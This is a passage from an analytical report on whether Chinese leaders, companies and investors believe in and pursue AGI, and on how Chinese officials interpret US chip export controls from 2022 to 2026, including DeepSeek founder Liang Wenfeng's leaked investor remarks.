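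The mention is also very short, taking up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks, doesn't mention AGI. But Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One reply to the LessWrong post argues that a Five-Year Plan might matter more than the 2017 plan did, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the Five-Year Plan's priorities. That argument is stronger for numerical targets, since it would be hard to judge a provincial leader by how well a province had explored a path.

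The sentence also closely resembles the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, which already mentioned exploring paths to AGI, including robots. National officials may have adopted a phrase that local officials and scientists had used for years. If so, its appearance in the plan is better evidence of those scientists' influence than of sudden alarm among top leaders.

### What the Chinese government and companies have paid for

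The official programme with the most detailed targets is called AI+. 国务院 (2025), the State Council or cabinet, set out its goals in August 2025. They include more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, with a focus on six areas, including science, industry and public administration. Chan found no direct reference to AGI in the programme. Local governments have copied the numbers. 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets the same 90% target for the city of Chongqing and adds a target for a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Local officials will have to report on these goals, and they can meet them with AI not much better than today's.

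Two large spending commitments announced in early 2025 could be read as preparation for AGI. In January the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years in investment, loans and other support for AI. In February the technology company Alibaba said it would spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal.

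ChinaTalk's Skeptic divides each figure by the number of years it covers. The Bank of China's money comes to $28 billion a year and also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aviation. The Skeptic doubts that much of it will pay for AGI research, because state banks prefer mature technologies to long shots. Alibaba's comes to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google each spent between $52 billion and $78 billion in 2024.

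The gap has since grown. Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. That is an average of about $160 billion each, or nine times the annual spending Alibaba promised in 2025. The equivalent ratio for 2024 was about four. Chinese spending is no longer small by ordinary standards, but it has not grown as fast as American spending.

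A shortage of chips might explain this better than a lack of belief. The Believer says that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls let it buy them. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among smaller data centres that often stood partly idle. The Skeptic argues that investors and officials who thought AGI was imminent would have brought the chips together.

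The government has since started to do some of this. The new Five-Year Plan includes a national network to send work to underused data centres, and stricter control over where local governments build new ones. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that the purpose is to get more out of scarce hardware. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the plan also "explores" building ultra-large clusters. Pooling computing power would help a country that wanted to train a very large model, but also one that wanted cheaper AI for its factories. It would be much stronger evidence of belief in AGI if a single laboratory could use most of the pool.

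Investors' behaviour has changed more than the government's. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reports that venture funding in China fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion in early 2025. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first outside round by June 2026, and sought more in July at a valuation of $71 billion. About 40% of the first round came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. A national fund for the AI industry also took part, so some state money now backs a company that openly puts AGI ahead of profit.

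### The dispute over what Chinese leaders believe

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI, and readers of the official summary reached opposite conclusions. Rinehart (2025), in *China’s AI Strategy*, stressed its call for an "application-oriented approach" and concluded that China was racing to adopt AI, not to reach AGI. Johnson stressed Xi's call to seize the opportunity and "win the advantage", and read it as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Xi asked for both basic research and practical uses, so each could find support for their reading. China's leaders have also heard from at least one scientist with a serious interest in AGI. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the session, thinks AGI would require a machine to process data and also to sense its physical and social surroundings and adjust to them as it acts.

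Johnson makes the strongest case that AGI is central to Chinese policy. He argues that the government treats advanced research and widespread adoption as parts of a single strategy, in which adoption brings economic growth and political support while research leads towards AGI. But much of his evidence concerns large models, agents and basic research, which a government would also want if it saw AI as an industrial technology. When Xi urged scientists in 2018 to venture into AI's uncharted zones, he did not use the term AGI, but Johnson infers that he had it in mind. Almost any ambitious statement about AI could be read this way.

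ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won its debate. It found no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI within years, no central project to build it and no attempt to concentrate resources on one. But it also criticised the debate's question, because start-up founders, investors and officials in China want different things. ChinaTalk warned that its verdict reflected early 2025 and might not last.

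More recent judgements are less confident that China lacks interest in AGI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists that September and observed that the old certainty was weakening. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, said that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that Chinese leaders now care about it far more than any other technology. But he thinks they interpret each new development without assuming that it leads to AGI. In the United States, by contrast, people respond to every safety incident or mathematical result by immediately asking whether AGI is close.

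Chan also thinks China has different aims, though he names Liang and Wu as exceptions. He says Chinese companies compete to make AI cheaper, get more people to use it and build it into cars, phones and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because the government rewards such work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute disagrees about the companies and calls himself an outlier. He told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and recursive self-improvement more than most people realise. DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as a goal, and other companies have talked on earnings calls about getting AI to improve itself. But he adds that Chinese firms see themselves as fast followers and expect American companies to solve the hard problems of safety and security first.

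These specialists disagree less than their labels suggest, because Sheehan is talking mainly about political leaders and Chorzempa about companies. An American official could conclude that China believes in AGI by quoting only Chorzempa, or that it doesn't by quoting only Sheehan. The leaders' belief matters more for an arms agreement because they would decide whether to cheat, but the companies' belief matters too because they would build whatever the agreement was meant to limit.

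China's support for open models is further evidence that its leaders may not expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest. Leaders who expected that would have good reason to keep their best models from the United States, yet most leading Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. Xi again praised open source at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and company leaders there reported no official pressure to stop, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But free models also win customers and influence abroad, and a country that is behind gives away fewer secrets by publishing than the leading country would. According to press reports that summer, Beijing was considering limiting exports of its most advanced models.

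### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

On 20 May 2026 Liang spoke to prospective investors for almost four hours, and in July a transcript spread across Chinese social media. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was genuine, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). 虎嗅网 published the full text in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warning that names and figures might be wrong because software had transcribed the recording and AI had edited the transcript. But a firm that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a *National Business Daily* report. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had described the same message on 22 May, two months before the leak. Days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding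 round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The main points are therefore probably authentic, but the exact numbers are less certain.

Liang said that DeepSeek works only on AGI and that its products are by-products. He compared progress to a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons through a problem before answering, and the step for 2026 was agents. Continual learning would come next, letting a model keep learning on the job as an employee does. He then expected a "singularity", at which AI could do almost everything people can, including developing its own successor. AI would master robots only after that. In another collection of his remarks, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he called the singularity gradual and said that DeepSeek builds models first for its own use because that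 is the fastest way to AGI.

This is recursive self-improvement, and it closely resembles what American laboratories expect. Liang has also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into it. He had a reason to talk about AGI to this audience, since a distant goal excuses a company from making profits now, but few people would spend that much on something they didn't believe in.

Liang did not seem to expect the winner to take everything. He thought three or four companies would be enough for a price war and doubted that makers of large models could keep most of the profits. He said he would be happy if DeepSeek became one of many huge AI companies, and that Anthropic's early lead in coding agents would soon disappear. He also planned to publish even DeepSeek's strongest models. So he accepts that AI will learn to improve itself, but not that this will bring lasting dominance, though some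 Americans attribute both beliefs to China. He was talking about markets, however, and a government might still expect a short lead to bring military advantages.

His view also suits a company that is behind. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, a twentieth of what its American rivals had. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* remarks that a follower naturally hopes the race is far from over, and notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

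Liang's complaint about chips weakens the Skeptic's argument that China lacks belief rather than hardware, because DeepSeek, at least, has the belief but not the chips. He said that DeepSeek had never tested how far it could improve its models by making them bigger, because it couldn't afford to. Training a model as large as the biggest in the world would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and the entire first funding round would not cover the cost.

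The Chinese state has not made up the difference. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its 950-series chips, 8% of the number Liang said he would need and fewer than Huawei sold to larger internet companies. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have given the laboratory most committed to AGI first claim on those chips. But Liang said his competitors needed them more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips elsewhere. He also told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed, though ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally.

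### AGI through robots, and self-improvement under other names

Many Chinese scientists expect a different route to AGI from Liang's. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that company founders, academics and heads of state laboratories often describe some version of the same loop. As Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), explains it, engineers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world. They then give it hands and feet, so that it can act and see what happens. Engineers use the results to train the model, and the improved model goes through the loop again.

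Supporters of this approach think text is too narrow a source of experience. Zhang Bo, who pioneered the study of robotic intelligence in China in the 1980s, argues that real intelligence appears only when a machine can perceive the world, act on it and learn from the result. Wu of Alibaba similarly says that a model trained on a fixed collection of data can learn only what people have already expressed. *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), from the government think tank 中国信息通信研究院, takes up a similar idea, describing models that improve by themselves through contact with the real world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by American researchers at CSET, describes efforts in that city to move towards general AI by exposing systems to real-world problems.

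Qian calls the government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is the field's term for being convinced that AGI is near and will transform the world. She describes a bottom-up movement in which scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to official goals such as AI+. Some of their ideas have reached China's leaders. The Five-Year Plan's reference to swarms resembles a 2025 speech on AGI by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, and its pairing of general and industry-specific models matches an argument that the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory made in 2024. However, Qian thinks the government probably supports robots more because it is worried about a shrinking workforce than because it is interested in machines that improve themselves.

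Resources may also have shaped the theory. A country with many factories and few advanced chips has a reason to believe that intelligence comes from robots rather than software, and the reverse is true of a country with plenty of chips. If AGI depends on contact with the physical world, the usual comparison of budgets is misleading, because some of what Americans regard as ordinary industrial spending would also be spending on AGI. That makes Johnson's claim that adoption and AGI research belong to one strategy more plausible. But if every factory robot counts as AGI spending, no Chinese budget could be evidence against a belief in AGI.

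There isn't a single Chinese theory either. Qian describes DeepSeek as focused on models that combine text with images and other data. In the leaked remarks, Liang called such models a component, not the main task, and said that world models, which simulate how the physical world will respond to an action, had little to do with the limits of intelligence. He also put robots after self-improvement, whereas many of the scientists Qian quotes would use robots to help achieve it. An American who expected all Chinese laboratories to pursue AGI through robots would misjudge DeepSeek, the best known of them.

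Qian mainly warns about laboratories that automate AI research without describing it in American terms. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that recorded how AI agents used tools and fed the records back into training. The institute said the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organization used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

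These reports show why counting references to AGI is a poor way to measure what Chinese laboratories are doing. They do not show that either laboratory is close to a runaway loop. People can still choose every experiment at a company where AI writes most of the code, and a new network design may be no better than the old ones.

Mirror-imaging can therefore lead analysts to miss a real race as well as to see one that does not exist. An analyst who expects a race to look American will search for a secret national project, enormous clusters and executives who predict superintelligence, and may conclude that nothing is happening if these are missing. In December 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that China did not seem very AGI-pilled to him, for which he said "Thank god". He may have been right about the government, but MiniMax and the Shanghai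 institute were already doing work that an American laboratory might have called a step towards AGI.

This affects what an agreement should cover. If the two governments banned projects that aim at AGI, an American laboratory might fall under the ban because of what its executives say about AGI, while a Chinese one doing similar work might not. A limit on the size of training runs or on automated research would apply to both laboratories, and inspectors would not need to decide what anybody believed.

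### Why the evidence of belief grew stronger by 2026

In 2024 some Americans said that China was racing to AGI, and by 2026 there was more evidence for this claim. They may have been right all along, US conduct may have helped make the claim true, or progress in AI may have changed minds in both countries.

The claim was partly right about the companies from the start. By early 2025 Liang had already called AGI his company's destination, and the head of Moonshot had called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The leaked transcript described Liang's existing ambition more fully. The claim was much weaker as a description of the government. If Chinese leaders had been racing since 2023, the industry ministry would hardly have asked for data centres with 1,024 chips, and Liang would not have needed to tell investors in 2026 that he couldn't afford to train the largest models.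 Both facts could be consistent with a secret programme, but they are not evidence of one.

The claim that China is racing to build AGI could also have helped to make itself true. American officials who believe it restrict China's access to chips and announce a race of their own. Chinese officials then reason that the United States would not do this unless AGI mattered a great deal. They put more money into AGI, and the Americans take this as proof that they were right. This can happen without anyone lying, and the original mistake becomes harder to find because later evidence supports the claim. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China’s fast follower*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Gwern's version of the argument.

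There is some evidence that this has happened. Triolo finds the new Five-Year Plan more concerned with security than its predecessor, which the government drafted before the American chip controls of October 2022. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with 6 in the old one. He also finds military language about storming fortified positions and winning the initiative in "fierce international competition", which he compares with the American plan's aim of unchallenged technological dominance.

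But the competitive language is older than the controls. The 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition and told officials to seize the strategic initiative. China had set up its first large chip fund in 2014. The controls have given China a stronger reason to make its own chips, but a country that saw AI only as a useful industry would also want a secure supply. None of this shows that Chinese leaders started to believe in AGI because Americans did. Chinese documents or testimony citing American conduct as a reason to fund AGI research would be much better evidence.

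The argument that the Americans could provoke a race also assumes that none was under way in 2024. Gwern based this on Steve Hsu's report that he had found no interest in an AI arms race on a visit to China. But the forum post also quotes an episode of Hsu's podcast about his travels, in which he described a "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI and said that national plans were in place to build data centres and make the necessary chips. People can be confident of keeping up without wanting to come first, but China in 2024 was not as indifferent as Gwern's summary suggests.

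Progress in AI explains the timing better than American speeches do. The 2017 plan followed the defeat at Go. The Politburo first used the term AGI a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and held its study session on AI in April 2025, three months after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Investors changed their minds in the same way. Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI "delusional", but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Chinese researchers have since published more papers on AI that would direct its own improvement, and many Americans have brought forward their estimates of when AGI will arrive over the same period.

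It is hard to tell from the dates whether progress in AI or American pressure changed Chinese views, because technical and political events often came close together. Washington imposed its first major chip controls in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, so the Politburo's statement in April 2023 could have been a response to either or both. Comparing China with countries that the United States has not tried to restrict would be more informative. If governments and investors in those countries have also come to take AGI more seriously since 2023, progress in AI is probably the main cause. If views have changed much more in China, American pressure probably contributed.

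American conduct probably influenced Chinese policy on chips more than progress in AI did, but that progress had more influence on what Chinese companies and investors believe. If so, gentler American language might calm Chinese officials but would do little to change the minds of people like Liang, who formed their expectations by building the technology. A few more breakthroughs could lead Chinese leaders to share those expectations, even if Washington did nothing to provoke them.

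## How Chinese officials read American chip export controls

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had usually drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) reported in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that it held high-level seminars on the match. Some PLA thinkers concluded that AI could take over part of a commander's work and that fighting might one day move too fast for people to follow.

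In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to compare what the PLA published after AlphaGo with a statistical estimate of what it would have published without it. Xiao found a significant rise in writing on military AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao's conclusion that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

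What a country's companies can build is a reasonable guide to what its government might be able to use. Assuming that a company acts for its government goes further, and in 2016 that assumption would have been wrong about DeepMind, a London laboratory whose American owner made most of its money from advertising. A Chinese officer might have made it anyway, because China's own policy is to merge civilian and military technology. That would be mirror-imaging, or assuming that another country works like one's own, though the evidence for it is one scholar's interpretation of the texts. The assumption has since become more accurate. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

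An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests that worry about AlphaGo helped persuade the Chinese government to fund AI. When Washington restricted chip sales six years later, Chinese officials knew this time that the American state was involved, but they still had to work out its aims.

### What Washington restricted in October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced new export controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or parts for a supercomputer, or to equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips. Logic chips, which do the calculating, counted as advanced at 16 or 14 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mean newer technology), and memory chips had similar thresholds. Americans also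 needed a licence to help such factories.

The rules also applied to many foreign manufacturers. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal account, explains that every high-end chip in the world has some connection to the United States and that China had no equally good domestic substitutes. Washington could therefore try to stop China from using, making or developing such chips, wherever they came from.

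The bureau called the changes "targeted" and gave military and human-rights reasons for them. It said that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and monitor its own citizens. It did not restrict less advanced chips, and it issued a temporary licence to protect companies that made parts in China for use elsewhere. It would consider applications from foreign-owned chip factories in China case by case, while Chinese-owned factories could expect a refusal. American officials could cite these exceptions as proof of restraint. But a Chinese official could reply that a factory's ownership is a poor guide to whether its chips will end up in a missile, and that the rule seemed designed to keep Chinese companies from learning to make advanced chips.

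Gregory Allen made a similar point in *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Earlier controls had mostly depended on whether a buyer was military, but the new ones applied to all of China. Allen wrote that they were also meant to reduce what China's best chipmakers could already do, and to stop China from ever again reaching certain levels of performance. The Biden administration intended to keep the performance thresholds fixed, so China would fall further behind as chips elsewhere improved.

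Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later defended applying the controls to the whole country by arguing that Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the armed forces, so Washington could not sell chips for civilian use and enforce a ban on military use. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, treats this difficulty in telling military from civilian AI as a cause of the rivalry. Because of it, a government worried only about military uses may still have to restrict civilian technology, and the other country will see its hospitals and car companies lose access to chips. Sullivan's argument resembles the Chinese reading of AlphaGo, since each government treats the other's companies as part of the state.

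### Sullivan's speech about the size of the lead

Sullivan had explained the thinking behind the controls three weeks before they appeared, in a speech published by the White House as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He added that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, which showed that export controls could also harm adversaries.

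China would have stayed behind under either policy. If the best chips double in performance every two years, a country that always stays two generations behind faces a constant fourfold gap. If controls instead freeze that country at today's best level, the gap grows to fourfold after four years and 32-fold after ten. Keeping China behind was already an aim of American policy, but Sullivan removed the limit on how far behind.

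American specialists also thought that the policy had changed fundamentally. The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a commentary on the website of the Center for a New American Security, said that Washington had designed the rules to "freeze" China's production of advanced chips. A columnist in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* emphasised the plan to weaken adversaries on the battlefield. A Chinese official could have concluded from American writing alone that the policy was hostile.

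### What Chinese leaders, newspapers and scholars have alleged

When Chinese officials and newspapers complain about "containment", they often allege that Washington wants to slow China down, and sometimes that it wants to keep China behind for good. The complaint can also mean that Washington wants to win a decisive lead in AI, but that claim comes mostly from Americans.

In his best-known statement, on 6 March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Yu (2024), in *China ‘under siege’*, notes that Xi had never before openly named the United States as the leader of such an effort. Xi said this containment had created severe challenges for China's development. According to the Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led ‘suppression’ of China*, he was speaking to people from private business and urged them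 to innovate and rely less on foreign technology.

In the accusation, Xi mentioned neither chips nor AI, and he did not say how long he thought Washington meant to hold China back. He probably had the chip controls in mind, but he had other complaints too. The next day his foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned the United States about Taiwan at his first press conference, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Xi also had a political reason to blame Washington, because China's economy was struggling. Yu thinks domestic politics and the economy influence China's policy towards the United States more than American containment does.

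State media have been more specific. China Daily's editorial *Banning tech exports to China counterproductive* (2022), published less than three weeks after the controls, quoted Sullivan's phrase about the lead as evidence that the controls had more than their stated military purpose. It accused the United States of protecting its "global tech hegemony" by crushing competitors, as it had supposedly done to Japan, Germany and France. Sullivan had applied the phrase to technologies such as advanced chips, but the editorial seemed to extend it to everything he had called strategically important, including biotechnology and clean energy. It also left out that his remark about imposing costs drew on the case of Russia. Still, the editorial's interpretation had some basis, because Sullivan had said that American leadership in all these fields was a national security imperative.

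The charge that Washington wants to crush commercial rivals fits the evidence less well. The Internet Governance Project, a research group opposed to the controls, cites an estimate it attributes to Federal Reserve economists that export controls cut the market value of the affected American companies by about $158 billion and that of their Chinese targets by $18 billion. A government that mainly wanted to help its own chip companies would hardly have chosen such a policy. The losses are better evidence that Washington had a security aim, though they do not show how far that aim went.

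In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's success, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) summed up American logic as "China must not lead". Lü Xiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the paper that Americans were panicking about Chinese AI. The article directly connects AI to the claim that Washington wants to keep China behind. But it also doubts that leading in AI will mean much, so its complaint about a supposed American obsession with leading looks like hostile inference rather than mirror-imaging.

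Chinese scholars who advise the government disagree about how bad relations are. According to Yu, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was cautiously optimistic in 2018 but warned in 2023 of a lasting chill. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University stresses that American decline is only relative and may not go as China expects. Fu Mengzi, of a think tank attached to China's security services, sees a security dilemma and has suggested that the two countries could still cooperate against piracy and drug trafficking. An official who agreed with Fu would be more open to the idea that Washington was acting partly out of fear, but none of these scholars was writing specifically about chips.

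### Why the suspicion is older than the 2022 controls

In April 2018 the United States banned ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had illegally sold equipment to Iran and then broken the terms of its settlement. The company was close to bankruptcy within months, and it survived because Xi personally asked Trump to intervene. Allen argues that this episode, not the 2022 controls, convinced Chinese leaders that they could never trust the United States on chips. China's science ministry soon published a list of 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, and the government later put another $35 billion into its main chip fund.

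If Allen is right, Chinese leaders read the 2022 controls as confirming a suspicion they already held. American officials made a similar judgement about China. One told Allen's team that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American technology from its chip industry was "already an eleven" before October 2022. The Biden administration concluded that restraint would not persuade China to stop pursuing self-reliance, so it tried to make that effort fail. Each government thought the other had already made up its mind, so both had less reason to hold back.

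Chinese officials may also have assumed that the United States thinks about supply chains as they do. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. A leader who sees supply chains as weapons will easily believe that a rival does too. But ZTE's near-collapse came two years before the speech, so Xi may have learned to see them that way from the United States.

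### How accurate the Chinese interpretation is

The claim that Washington wants to slow China's progress in advanced chips and military AI is correct, and American officials have never hidden it.

The design of the 2022 rules gives considerable support to the claim that Washington wants to keep China behind for good. The rules restricted chips, the tools for making chips and the components for making those tools. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists stopping China from developing its own chipmaking equipment among the strategic goals. Blocking those components would do little to weaken the weapons China has now, but it could greatly affect what China can build in ten years. Washington tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024, and blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations in March 2025.

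However, a policy with no end date may not be meant to last forever. Xiao's dissertation offers another explanation for the timing: states often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage. On this view, Washington acted in 2022 because China was getting close to making its own advanced chips. This could be true with or without a plan for permanent dominance, since a government that wanted to stay ahead forever would also act before its leverage ran out.

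Most of the evidence that Washington wants a decisive lead in AI is more recent than the 2022 controls. The bureau's 2022 announcement mentioned China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030, but it appeared nearly two months before ChatGPT. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said that the controls were originally meant to avoid giving a competitor something it could use against the United States. Generative AI later changed his administration's view of what it needed to restrict.

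The host, Nathan Labenz, asked Sullivan whether Chinese leaders were wrong to think America was trying to hold them down. Labenz said supporters of the controls kept changing their argument. He said they had first wanted to deny China advanced military applications, then frontier models, and now hoped the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan answered that he was "absolutely not" trying to deny China the benefits of AI, such as AI doctors. But he said he wanted the United States to be the first to develop very powerful AI, and that keeping advanced chips from China would help.

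Sullivan therefore confirmed part of the Chinese suspicion, but he did not describe a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. He expected the two countries to have to coexist indefinitely and rejected the idea that one side would simply win. He had left office by then and had strong reason to make his policy sound moderate, but no obvious reason to exaggerate his wish to win the race.

Other Americans have gone further. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas wrote that the controls and American industrial policy are together meant to set China back as far as possible and "catapult the United States toward" AGI. He says strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI will found a hundred-year dynasty. The Internet Governance Project similarly says that Biden's last major chip policy, a framework for rationing computing power around the world, was based on the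 assumption that superintelligence was imminent. Both are outside interpretations, and the Internet Governance Project wants to discredit the policy, so neither proves what officials intended.

Some of the most alarming language comes from company leaders. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies use their lead to persuade rivals to "give up competing with democracies" so that they would receive AI's benefits and not have to "fight a superior foe". Labenz thought this amounted to regime change. Sullivan said he respected Amodei but did not think the United States should try to change China's government. A Chinese reader who saw American companies as extensions of the state might give the essay more weight than Sullivan's answer, especially since Trump has made global AI dominance an official aim.

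Chinese leaders do not seem to be acting as though a final American victory were near. Patell and Guest warn that a government that expected such a victory and feared for its survival might start a war to prevent it. Labenz compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that he had seen no sign that China thought it had to fight over chips, and suggested that its leaders believed their own claims that the controls would fail. If so, they may think Washington wants lasting dominance but not expect it to succeed.

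### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

The controls never cut China off completely. Harithas projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators, the chips used for most AI work, by the end of 2025, including nearly 2.7 million Nvidia chips modified to meet American limits. The United States would have about 14.3 million, which would also be more powerful on average. Washington could have restricted the modified chips sooner if it had wanted the largest possible lead regardless of the consequences, though it did ban the first modified models in 2023.

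Trump's administration then reversed some of the policy. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20, one of the modified chips, and ordered officials to promote American AI exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips such as the much more powerful H200, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sullivan objected that selling the H20 contradicted the administration's own plan to stay ahead of China. His objection is evidence against the idea that American leaders share a single long-term plan, because the official most associated with the policy thought his successors were undermining it.

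As of early December 2026, companies can apply to sell some powerful chips to China, while the newest chips and much of the equipment for making them remain restricted. Washington tightened the limits again shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November. Members of Congress have introduced at least five bills to restrict sales further. One would cover Chinese use of American chips through cloud services, and another would require officials to refuse licences for advanced chips. The bills matter to Beijing even if they fail, because they show that a president's decision to loosen controls may not last.

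Commercial interests also affect American export controls. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, was a leading force behind a bill to restrict chipmaking equipment. China had opened a cybersecurity review of Micron after the 2022 controls. A Chinese official could easily mistake Micron's lobbying for part of a national strategy, or overlook the possibility that China's retaliation had given Micron a reason to lobby.

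Beijing's actions are better evidence than its statements of how it interpreted the loosening of American controls. It made Chinese companies seek approval before buying the H200, and in December 2025 it had told chipmakers that new factories must buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Chinese officials may have suspected that Washington wanted to make China dependent again before cutting it off. They may also have wanted to protect Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, or doubted that the American decision would last. These explanations are inferred from what the government did, and they could all be true.

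Trump's officials made the sales harder to see as reassurance by arguing that America would win if the world used its technology. Beijing could therefore take both the restrictions and the exports as bids for dominance. Depending on a rival's chips is still different from being denied them, because a buyer can stockpile chips, study them and train models on them. An official who calls both policies containment is using the word too loosely to explain much.

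### Whether any American act could have changed Beijing's mind

A belief about a rival's intentions is useful only if some possible action would count against it. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that Washington wants permanent dominance. The analyst expects a dominance-seeking government to loosen controls 30% of the time, perhaps to earn money or create dependence, and a government with narrower aims to do so 60% of the time. When Washington loosens the controls, Bayes' rule lowers the analyst's estimate to

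(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 54%.

If Washington later tightens chip controls again, and the analyst considers this twice as likely from a dominance-seeking government, the estimated probability that Washington seeks dominance returns to 70%. An analyst who thinks both kinds of government are equally likely to loosen controls would have stayed at 70% throughout. The first analyst can learn from American behaviour but has seen mixed evidence, while the second decided in advance that loosening reveals nothing about American aims. The available Chinese statements do not show which analyst Chinese officials resemble more.

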